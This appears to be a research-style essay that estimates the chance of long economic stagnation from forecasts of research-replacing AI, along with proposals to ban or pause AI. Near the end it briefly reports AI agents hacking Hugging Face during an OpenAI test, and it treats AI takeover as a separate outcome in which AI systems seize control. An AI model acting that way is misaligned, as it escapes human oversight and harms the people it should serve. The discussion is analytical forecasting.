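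Technology can keep advancing everywhere even if only one country removes the limit and automates research, because other countries can use its ideas. For example, a country might do 5 percent of the world's research and automate all of it. If its research effort then grows 10 percent a year while effort elsewhere stays constant, after 31 years it will be doing more research than the rest of the world combined. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that restrictions would therefore generally need global coordination to last. This is a strong reply when the bottleneck is a law or a habit, unless every country keeps the same restriction. It doesn't apply when the bottleneck is a task that no machine can do.

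## Calculating the remaining probability of stagnation

To calculate the probability of stagnation from a forecast of when AI will arrive, we also need to know how likely stagnation is if the AI comes too late and how likely it is if the AI comes in time.

### The formula and its terms

The remaining probability of stagnation, P, depends on three inputs:

- q, the chance that research-replacing AI arrives before the deadline
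- c, the chance of stagnation if it does not
- r, the chance of stagnation even though it does

The AI either arrives before the deadline or it doesn't. The chance that it doesn't and growth then ends is (1 − q)c. The chance that it does and growth ends anyway is qr. Adding the two gives

P = (1 − q)c + qr

For example, if q is 33 percent, c is 52 percent and r is zero, the AI arrives in time in 330 of 1,000 possible futures, and none of these stagnate. About 350 of the other 670 (52 percent) stagnate, so P is about 35 percent.

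The same formula can also be written as

P = c − q(c − r)

As q rises from 0 to 100 percent, P changes linearly from c to r. If c is 52 percent and r is zero, each 10-point increase in q lowers the probability of stagnation by about 5 points.

All three inputs must use the same deadline and the same definition of stagnation. AI that arrives after the deadline counts as not arriving, even if it later ends the stagnation. The no-AI probability, c, accounts for other ways to keep growth going, such as genetic enhancement or a rising share of people in research. It is also conditional on AI failing to arrive, and a world in which that happens may differ from today's in other ways. The last input, r, covers futures in which people could use AI for research but forbid it, or in which some task that only humans can do delays everything else.

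### Exchanging MacAskill's and Lifland's inputs

When r is zero, the formula gives 35 percent for MacAskill's implied inputs (q = 33 percent, c = 52 percent) and 5 percent for Lifland's (q = 80 percent, c = 25 percent). These results match their overall probabilities, but this only checks the arithmetic, because Lifland calculated both values of c by dividing those probabilities by 1 − q. The formula is more useful for combining one author's q with the other's c.

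| | MacAskill's c (52 percent) | Lifland's c (25 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's q (33 percent) | 35 percent | 17 percent |
| Lifland's q (80 percent) | 10 percent | 5 percent |

MacAskill's probability of stagnation would have fallen to about 10 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's AI forecast, and to about 17 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's view of a world without AI.

How much of the disagreement AI timelines explain, in percentage points, depends on which input we change first. If we start from MacAskill's 35 percent and switch to Lifland's q first, the estimate falls by about 25 of the 30 points between them, so AI timelines would explain 82 percent of the gap. If we change c first, q accounts for only the remaining 12 points, or 39 percent.

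A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because it turns multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. The sevenfold gap is the product of a 3.35-fold difference in 1 − q and a 2.09-fold difference in c. The share due to AI timelines is

log 3.35 / log 7 = 62 percent

In a footnote to *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland writes that timelines are doing "about half of the work" on his skepticism. The two figures agree once we account for his skepticism also covering how long stagnation would last, which he estimates to be about 1.5 times shorter than MacAskill does. The total difference is then 7 × 1.5, or about 10.5-fold, and timelines account for log 3.35 / log 10.5, or 51 percent, of it.

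Lifland was also more confident in his conclusion than in his judgment of either input. He was 85 percent confident that MacAskill's 33 percent estimate for transformative AI was too low, and 75 percent confident that the 52 percent estimate for stagnation without it was too high. He was 95 percent confident that the overall 35 percent estimate was too high. This is reasonable, since either error could make MacAskill's total too high. By confidence, he meant the chance that an ideal reasoner with today's evidence would agree with him that an estimate was too high or too low.

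He was less sure of his own estimate of 80 percent, and thought further reflection could change it to anywhere from 60 to 90 percent. That range gives a 2.5 to 10 percent chance of stagnation with his own value of c, and 5 to 21 percent with MacAskill's.

The formula has no separate place for catastrophes, although Lifland's 80 percent assumes that none comes first. We can add one by multiplying everything by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 90 percent in MacAskill's forecast. His c is then 58 percent, the figure for the growth scenarios alone, instead of 52. Lifland's q with this higher c gives

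0.9 × 0.2 × 0.58 = 10 percent

which is the same as before. The treatment of catastrophe changes c noticeably but has almost no effect on the result of the exchange.

### Using several deadlines

Lifland's calculation uses 2100 as the deadline, but nobody knows the real one. For a forecast about this century, AI that arrives in 2099 would probably be too late to affect growth by 2100. Davidson used 2080 for a similar reason. The deadline could be even earlier if the number of researchers peaks before the population does.

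Instead of choosing one date, we can give each possible deadline a weight and average the chances that AI arrives before it. Suppose 2050 gets a weight of one quarter, 2080 one half and 2100 one quarter. Cotra's 2020 forecast gives transformative AI a 50, 70 and 80 percent chance of arriving by those dates, so

q = ¼ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.70 + ¼ × 0.80 = 0.675

With c at 52 percent and r at zero, the remaining probability is 0.325 × 0.52, or about 17 percent. A single deadline would have given 10 percent if set at 2100, or 26 percent if set at 2050.

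The weights are only illustrative, and uncertainty about the forecast matters more. Cotra's low and high estimates for 2080 were 40 and 90 percent, which give remaining probabilities of stagnation of 31 and 5 percent if the deadline is 2080.

A stricter definition of stagnation gives AI a later deadline. In the Empty Planet model, a falling population takes until at least 2187 to bring growth below 0.1 percent a year. AI that arrived in 2150 could still prevent that, so the later deadline raises q. But we can't combine this deadline with a c of 52 percent, because that figure comes from a forecast about slow growth by 2100. Another century of falling population would make near-zero growth more likely in a world without AI, so c may rise as well.

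### Repeating the calculation with current forecasts

The same calculation works with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, whose answers imply a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. The panel gave no figure for 2080, but interpolating linearly between those two probabilities gives about 69 percent.

| Deadline | Weight | Cotra, 2020 | Expert panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
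| 2050 | ¼ | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2080 | ½ | 70 percent | 69 percent |
| 2100 | ¼ | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Average (q) | | 67.5 percent | 64 percent |
| Remaining probability if c is 52 percent | | 17 percent | 19 percent |

The straight line makes little difference because the chance of AGI by 2080 must be between 60 and 80 percent, which puts the remaining probability between 16 and 21 percent.

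Six years of rapid AI progress have not lowered the result, partly because Cotra was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters of her time, while the panel represents a much wider range of opinion. The two forecasts also concern different milestones. Both give a 20 percent chance that the AI they describe does not arrive this century, so the remaining probability is at least about 10 percent, as long as c is 52 percent and no deadline falls after 2100.

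The panel may well be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics had accused him of believing the hype.

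Evidence like this could lead the panel to forecast an earlier date for AGI, if it arrives this century, or a higher probability that it arrives this century. The next table shows the effects of both changes, with the same deadlines and with c at 52 percent.

| Change to the panel's forecast | q | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Dates 15 years earlier, still 80 percent by 2100 | 74 percent | 14 percent |
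| 90 percent by 2100, same dates if AGI arrives | 72 percent | 14 percent |
| Both changes | 83 percent | 9 percent |

Todd's evidence supports earlier dates much better than it supports the higher chance by 2100.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an automated coder will arrive. Lifland gives a 50 percent chance of this by January 2030 but reaches 90 percent only in October 2070. Halstead reaches 90 percent in January 2050, and Kokotajlo in April 2030.

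Research-replacing AI should come even later, so Lifland's forecast implies at least a 10 percent chance that it will not have arrived by late 2070. If late 2070 were the deadline, the remaining probability of stagnation would be at least 2.5 percent with Lifland's value of c and at least 5 percent with MacAskill's.

These forecasts also leave out the chance that governments slow AI down. If there is a 10 percent chance of a slowdown that lasts past the deadline, a q of 90 percent falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. With c at 52 percent, the remaining probability of stagnation then rises from 5 to 10 percent. A small chance of a lasting slowdown can double the probability of stagnation when AI otherwise looks nearly certain to arrive by the deadline.

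### When the with-AI probability starts to matter

All the results so far use r = 0. This causes little error when q is low, because most of the probability of stagnation then comes from AI arriving late or never. As q approaches 100 percent, most of the probability comes from r instead.

Suppose q is 95 percent, c is 52 percent and r is 5 percent. Then

P = 0.05 × 0.52 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.026 + 0.0475 = 7.4 percent

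Nearly two thirds of the remaining probability of stagnation comes from futures in which the AI arrives in time. If r were zero, the total would be 2.6 percent.

| q | r = 0 | r = 1 percent | r = 5 percent | r = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 35 percent | 35 percent | 36 percent | 38 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent | 14 percent | 18 percent |
| 95 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.6 percent | 7.4 percent | 12 percent |
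| 99 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 5.5 percent | 10 percent |

Once q exceeds c/(c + r), r contributes more to the remaining probability of stagnation than c does. With c at 52 percent and r at 5 percent, that threshold is 91 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the AI will arrive in time should therefore spend little effort deciding between 95 and 97 percent. It would be more useful to ask whether societies would let the AI do research, and whether humans would still do any of the tasks.

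Lifland's 25 percent figure for c assumes that r is zero. If r were 2 percent, the 80 percent of futures with the AI would supply 1.6 points of his 5 percent total, leaving 3.4 for the 20 percent without it, and his c would be 17 percent. If r were 5 percent, his c would be only 5 percent, and any r above 6.25 percent would push his total above 5 percent. MacAskill's c falls only from 52 to 50 percent if r is 5 percent. So the comparison between MacAskill's 52 percent and Lifland's 25 percent for a world without AI is much less secure than it looks.

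The value of r also depends on which AI milestone q refers to. Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, implies very fast growth, so r is close to zero by definition. AGI is defined by what it can do, so a world could have AGI without using it. A forecast of AGI should therefore have a higher q and a higher r than a forecast of transformative AI. Combining q for AGI with r for transformative AI underestimates the probability of stagnation.

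Lifland did not think the distinction mattered much. He used 80 percent both for transformative AI and for the possibility of building systems that plan and can outperform people at tasks important for gaining power. Using the same number makes sense only if he thought people were very unlikely to have such AI and make little use of it.

Davidson's forecast of a virtual worker by 2080 can fill in all three terms, though for slow growth and not stagnation. With q at 45 percent, c at 64 and r at 13, the formula gives

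0.55 × 0.64 + 0.45 × 0.13 = 41 percent

The virtual worker is fairly similar to the AGI in the 2026 panel's forecast, since both are about work that doesn't require a body. Replacing Davidson's 45 percent with the panel's 69 percent lowers the chance of slow growth to

0.31 × 0.64 + 0.69 × 0.13 = 29 percent

Futures with a virtual worker account for about a seventh of the total probability of stagnation in Davidson's own forecast, but nearly a third after the change. A more confident AI forecast therefore makes the result depend more on the doubtful 13 percent figure.

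### Why the inputs are not independent

So far, each exchange has changed q but not c. Changing only q is convenient but usually wrong, because some facts affect both. If new ideas are very hard to find, AI is less likely to arrive in time, and growth is more likely to end without it.

Suppose research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that AI never leaves growth to stagnate if it arrives in time.

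| | AI arrives in time | Stagnation if it does not | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is easy | 95 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| Research is hard | 55 percent | 70 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Average | 75 percent | 45 percent | 16 percent |

The correct remaining probability is the average of 1 and 31.5 percent, or about 16 percent. Multiplying the averages in the bottom row (0.25 × 0.45) gives only about 11 percent.

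The formula itself is still correct, but 45 percent is the wrong value for c. If the AI fails to arrive, we have learned something about research. It fails in 5 percent of the easy futures and 45 percent of the hard ones, so 90 percent of the futures without it are hard. The chance of stagnation in those futures is

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 65 percent

and 0.25 × 0.65 gives the correct 16 percent. Someone who estimates c by imagining today's world with AI simply removed will tend to get something closer to 45. A better method is to imagine that it is 2100 and AI still can't replace researchers, then ask what probably went wrong.

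What We Owe The Future says in an endnote that its method for comparing ways to improve the future has the same problem, because the expected value of a product need not equal the product of the expected values. MacAskill adds that this matters little for the book's purposes. It can matter a lot when calculating the probability of stagnation, since the error in this example is almost a third of the correct answer.

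For the same reason, c may change when new evidence raises q, and the kind of evidence determines whether c rises or falls. Suppose we learn that AI is easier to build than we thought, so that its chance of arriving rises to 98 percent if research is easy and 76 percent if research is hard. Or suppose we learn nothing specific to AI but become 80 percent sure that research is easy. Both discoveries raise q from 75 to 87 percent.

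| Evidence | q | c | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 percent | 65 percent | 16 percent |
| AI is easier to build | 87 percent | 66 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Research is probably easy | 87 percent | 55 percent | 7.1 percent |

Progress in AI could be evidence about AI alone or about research as a whole. If models improve because companies buy more chips, that is weak evidence about how hard it is to find ideas in chemistry. But if AI finds useful results all over science with little effort, research as a whole may have more easy discoveries left than economists thought, and c should fall too.

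This makes the exchange between MacAskill and Lifland less exact than it looks. Lifland thought AI would probably arrive, so its absence by 2100 would suggest to him that something had gone badly wrong. MacAskill expected no transformative AI in two thirds of futures, and many of those would be ordinary. If he had adopted Lifland's q, the few remaining futures without AI might have looked worse to him, and his c might have risen above 52 percent. The 10 percent in the exchange would then be too low, though it would be too high if he had changed his mind because research looked easier in general.

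Other factors can make both late AI and stagnation more likely. A world culture hostile to technology would slow AI and discourage other research, and a falling population reduces the number of people working on both. A shortage of workers could instead speed up AI by giving companies a stronger reason to automate. Overall, because the inputs depend on each other, simply multiplying them seems more likely to underestimate the probability of stagnation than to overestimate it.

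The deadline belongs in this list as well. If research effort shrinks early, AI has less time to arrive, and growth is also more likely to fade without it. Suppose c is 70 percent with a deadline of 2050, 52 percent with 2080 and 34 percent with 2100. The average is still 52. With Cotra's forecast and the same weights as before, the remaining probability is

¼ × 0.5 × 0.70 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.52 + ¼ × 0.2 × 0.34 = 18 percent

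compared with 17 percent when c is the same for every deadline. This effect is small enough to ignore in such a rough estimate, whereas the effect of easy and hard research is not.

Dependence between q and r has the opposite effect. Suppose r is 2 percent if research is easy and 10 percent if it is hard, for an average of 6 percent. AI arrives more often in the easy futures, so the true contribution is 3.7 percentage points, while multiplying the averages gives 4.5. In this example, the overestimate of 0.8 percentage points offsets only a small part of the earlier error.

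### Why subtracting explosive growth does not work

Some forecasts give only a probability of explosive growth. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the combined probability of stagnation and ordinary growth, so the result is an upper limit on the probability of stagnation.

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent. Subtracting that from 100 percent gives 70 percent, which overstates the chance of stagnation, because he puts even slow growth at only 40 percent. If we again replace his AI forecast with the 2026 panel's, the chance of explosive growth rises to 42 percent and the chance of slow growth falls to 29 percent. Subtraction would then give 58 percent, twice the chance of slow growth.

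The error is even larger among forecasters who expect AI to arrive soon but not to make growth explode. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, panelists predicted growth in 2050 assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. The median expert expected advanced economies' total output to grow 5 percent that year, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in those economies would be at least 10 percent, and the same chance that it would be at least 11 percent in developing ones.

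Growth above 30 percent must be less likely than that. Subtraction would therefore give a chance of stagnation above 90 percent, even though the typical expert expects growth in rich countries to more than double in this scenario. These experts disagree with Davidson about how much AI will speed up growth, but that is no reason to think they expect stagnation.

Subtracting the probability of explosive growth from 100 percent does not even give a reliable upper limit on the probability of stagnation, because a future can contain both. Davidson counts growth as explosive if it stays above 30 percent for more than ten years, which would make the economy at least 14 times larger. The economy could then reach physical limits and stop growing, although the stagnant society would be very rich.

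### Published and calculated figures

The results above mix forecasts that people have made with figures calculated from them and with assumptions that nobody has defended.

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| 35 and 5 percent for stagnation | Published by MacAskill and Lifland |
| Lifland's q of 80 percent | Published |
| MacAskill's q of 33 percent | Inferred by Lifland |
| c of 52 and 25 percent | Calculated by Lifland, with r at zero |
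| Cotra's 50, 70 and 80 percent | Published |
| The panel's 80 percent by 2100 | Published |
| The panel's 40 percent by 2050 | Calculated from published answers |
| The panel's 69 percent by 2080 | Estimated with a straight line |
| Davidson's 45 percent for a virtual worker | Published |
| Davidson's 64 and 13 percent for slow growth | Calculated from his published tree |
| 10 and 17 percent after exchanging inputs | Calculated |
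| Weights for the three deadlines | Assumed |
| r of 5 percent | Assumed |
| Probabilities for easy and hard research | Invented for the example |

The 17 percent based on Cotra's forecast combines that forecast with a c that Lifland calculated from MacAskill's numbers and with deadlines that none of them chose, so it should not be quoted as Cotra's view. Likewise, the 19 percent based on the 2026 panel's forecast should not be quoted as the panel's view, because its members forecast AGI but did not estimate the chance of stagnation without it.

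## Whether a world without such AI could last for centuries

AI that can replace human researchers can still end stagnation if it arrives too late to prevent it. If growth faded in the 22nd century and the AI arrived in 2300, growth would resume after a century or two of lost progress. If nobody ever built such AI, or every country refused to use it, stagnation could be permanent. A calculation with a single deadline for the AI's arrival counts both futures as stagnation, so its result doesn't measure how long stagnation would last.

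### The chance of escape in any one year

If stagnation has begun and the AI has a constant 0.5 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 1/0.005, or 200 years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.995^t, which is 61 percent after a century, 8 percent after 500 years and 0.7 percent after 1,000.

The 0.5 percent figure is only an illustration, but it is low compared with current forecasts. In the 2026 expert panel's answers, the chance that AGI has not arrived halves between 2065 and 2100, which implies about a 2 percent chance of arrival each year if it has not already arrived.

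For stagnation to last thousands of years, the yearly chance of developing such AI has to fall toward zero. A shrinking population could cause this. If the chance starts at 0.5 percent and is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number falls 1 percent a year, all future yearly chances add up to only 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. The probability that such AI is never developed is then about e^(−0.5), or 61 percent.

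The yearly chance might also be far lower than 0.5 percent, perhaps because of some obstacle, such as a research task that no machine can do. The last row of the table gives this possibility a probability of 10 percent.

| Yearly chance that the AI arrives | No AI after 1,000 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Almost zero | 50 years |
| 0.5 percent | 0.7 percent | 200 years |
| Starts at 0.5 percent, falls 1 percent a year until a tenth is left | 43 percent | About 1,400 years |
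| Starts at 0.5 percent, falls 1 percent a year forever | 61 percent | Infinite |
| Probably 0.5 percent, but with a 10 percent probability of being 0.01 percent | 10 percent | 1,180 years |

MacAskill illustrates the expected length of stagnation in much the same way. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it lasts only a couple of centuries, he argues, a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years raises the average above 1,000:

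0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The unlikely case contributes 1,000 of those years, so the average depends mostly on whether 10 percent is a reasonable probability for a very long stagnation. The typical stagnation in this example still lasts about two centuries.

### What could make stagnation last

Stagnation would end if even one country restarted progress once. MacAskill accepts that some society would probably do so if the world stayed diverse. But he thinks much of the world already shares one culture, which could turn against science and technology, especially under a world government. Countries can also hold back from a technology together without a world government, as they have worldwide with human cloning.

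The notes to What We Owe The Future contain a good argument against permanent stagnation. A stagnant world would not have AGI, which might allow a government to keep its society's values unchanged forever. Cultures should therefore keep changing over many thousands of years, and eventually one would restart growth. Lifland gives less than a 5 percent chance that the world becomes uniform and stays so for millennia, partly because a stagnant world would have weaker tools for enforcing uniformity.

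Population decline would make a restart harder. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, reports that a worldwide average of 1.5 children per woman would leave about 100 million people in 500 years. Growing back to 10 billion at 1 percent a year would take another 460 years. MacAskill points out that nobody would have more children for the sake of technology centuries away, so people would need another reason to want larger families.

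Lifland replies that a few cultures with high birth rates would be enough, because they would eventually dominate. For example, a group of 10 million people growing 2 percent a year would reach 10 billion in about 350 years. MacAskill doubts that such groups would keep their birth rates, since modern secular culture has already changed some of them. They would also have to value research, and a group that kept its distance from modern culture might not.

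Continued population decline cannot explain the longest stagnation, because humanity would die out first. A population of 10 billion that shrank by 1 percent a year would fall to one person in about 2,300 years. For stagnation to last ten thousand years, the population would have to stop shrinking at some low level and then not grow for millennia.

Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. One collapse would be evidence that others are likely. In an example from MacAskill's notes, there is a 90 percent probability that civilization is sturdy and has a 1 percent chance of collapse per century, and a 10 percent probability that it is fragile and has a 40 percent chance. The overall chance of a first collapse is about 5 percent. If one happens, civilization is probably fragile, so the chance of a second collapse after recovery rises to about 33 percent.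 But even if each recovery had a 40 percent chance of ending in another collapse, the chance of five more in a row would be only 1 percent. A very long series would require each collapse to make recovery harder, perhaps by using up easily reached fuel.

In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland estimates that the expected length of a stagnation is 600 years, with less than a 2 percent chance of it lasting ten thousand years or more. Even that small chance could add substantially to the expected length. If 2 percent of stagnations lasted exactly ten thousand years, they would contribute 200 of the 600 years, and the rest would average about 400 years.

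Lifland and MacAskill seem to disagree more about the extreme case than about the typical one. Lifland's figures imply a chance below 0.1 percent (5 percent times 2 percent) that the world enters a ten-thousand-year stagnation this century. The same calculation for MacAskill gives 3.5 percent, but it uses a 10 percent figure that he offered as an illustration, not a forecast. Lifland's lower figure seems more reasonable, because all the causes they discuss would have to persist through thousands of years of cultural change.

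### Proposals to halt AI

A ban could keep the yearly chance that someone builds such AI near zero, even if people knew how to build it. Campaigners and legislators have proposed several bans since 2025. An open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from technology, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, has the strictest terms. It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and make a worldwide ban an aim of US foreign policy. An earlier bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers.

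Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI to advance more slowly but not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". In November he proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. Parekh's *AI* (2026) compares this period with the much shorter one Anthropic has adopted for itself.

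| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Data center bill | New data centers | When Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development of advanced AI | When a new federal agency has set rules |
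| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence | No end date |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new model to improve later ones | After 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of a new model to improve later ones | After 14 days |

Whether the permanent ban would cause stagnation depends on what counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That would probably cover AI that could replace researchers, even if it were no better than a good human scientist. If the definition covered only AI far beyond human ability, companies could legally replace researchers with less capable systems.

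Many supporters of a halt want to keep AI tools for science. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls for an end to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but also says controllable AI could drive discovery and cure diseases. Such tools would delay stagnation and might prevent it if they kept taking over new research tasks.

### Who supports a halt

Support for preparing to slow AI development has grown quickly among people who work on AI. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports on a July statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case this ever becomes necessary. The statement followed an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according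 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Governments are much less willing. In September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the American bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers back a bill to ban superintelligence, which the government opposes.

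The open letter is weak evidence of what the public wants, because its signatories chose to sign. The employees' statement doesn't show support for a ban either, since someone can want a way to slow AI development without wanting to stop it. Together they show that a temporary halt has serious supporters, but they show hardly any support for giving up capable AI forever.

### What a lasting halt would require

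A halt by one country or company would not keep the world stagnant, because it would not stop the others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, tries to solve this. Its members would ban superintelligence and any activity that materially advances toward it, because nobody knows how much further progress would be enough. Only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and each would help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from pursuing superintelligence.

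The draft compares itself with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. That treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since. Three exceptions in half a century are tolerable if the aim is to limit the number of weapons, but with AI, a single exception could be enough to end stagnation.

If a treaty banning such AI has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, it lasts 50 years on average and has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly chance of breakdown has to be below 0.07 percent. Countries would also be more tempted to leave as stagnation set in, because one that broke the ban could soon become far richer than the others. Cloning offers no comparable reward, so the restraint on it is a poor guide to how long a ban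 on AI would last.

A government that already had AGI could enforce a halt for much longer. It might use AI for surveillance and policing while forbidding its use in research. That scenario would count toward r, the chance of stagnation despite such AI. MacAskill's argument that culture keeps changing would offer little reassurance in that case, because he assumes that no such AI exists.

### The cost of a temporary halt

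Hanson expects a pause in innovation to last until well after birth rates recover, plausibly for many centuries. He warns on Overcoming Bias that slowing AI makes the deadline harder to meet.

A halt of a few years can cause a much longer delay if it pushes AI into the period of economic decline. In the earlier calculation from his formula, where the economy starts to shrink after 30 years, AI that needs 45 years' worth of innovation arrives after 51 years. If a 15-year halt comes first, AI needs the equivalent of 60 years' worth and arrives after about 100 years. If it needed 60 years' worth to begin with, it would never arrive after the same halt. But if AI is ten years away, a 15-year halt delays it by just 15 years, because the economy is still growing when work resumes.

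If a 20-year halt moved every date in the expert panel's forecast back by 20 years, the chance of AGI by 2100 would fall from 80 to about 69 percent. If the chance of stagnation without AI is 52 percent, the chance of stagnation this century would then rise from about 10 to 16 percent, or roughly 0.3 percentage points for each year of halt. Anthropic's 14 days, repeated over six generations of models, would total 84 days and add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

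The benefit would be a lower risk of catastrophe. If stagnation and an AI takeover were equally bad, a one-year halt would have to reduce the risk of takeover by more than 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about a hundredth of Lifland's 35 percent, but a tenth of MacAskill's 3 percent. Because stagnation can end and a takeover might not, a smaller reduction could still justify the halt. But a short delay might not achieve even that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the present race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that slowing down is not enough.

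Delay by itself matters little if the future is long. In his notes, MacAskill cites a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the classic version of this argument and gives a cautious estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for humans for another 500 million years. A century's delay would use up only 0.00002 percent of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. The argument is less persuasive to people who care mainly about those alive now, some of whom could die during a delay. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

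A delay that turns into stagnation is more dangerous than this arithmetic suggests, because civilization remains exposed to disasters throughout. MacAskill points out that this risk adds to the dangers of new technology, which the world would still have to face afterwards. If the chance of a civilization-ending disaster were 0.1 percent a year, 200 years of stagnation would add an 18 percent risk, and 600 years would add 45 percent. The case for a halt is therefore much stronger if it lasts a few years and has clear conditions for ending than if it is open-ended.

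### Why an AI takeover is a different outcome

In an AI takeover, AI systems take control from people and pursue their own goals. Systems capable of that could presumably also do research, so technology might advance faster than ever without benefiting humans. MacAskill writes that a takeover affects "which civilisation continues", not whether one does. Lifland thinks it at least 95 percent likely that a civilization run by misaligned AI would be bad.

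A low probability of stagnation is therefore not always good news. Lifland puts the chance that the world avoids stagnation this century at 95 percent, but AI takes over in more than a third of the futures that avoid it. Because he is confident that capable AI will arrive, he considers stagnation less likely and takeover more likely.

Technology could also stop advancing after an AI takeover, if the systems in control had no use for new technology. But income per person means little in a world where people own nothing or no longer exist, so a forecast is clearer if it gives takeover a separate probability.
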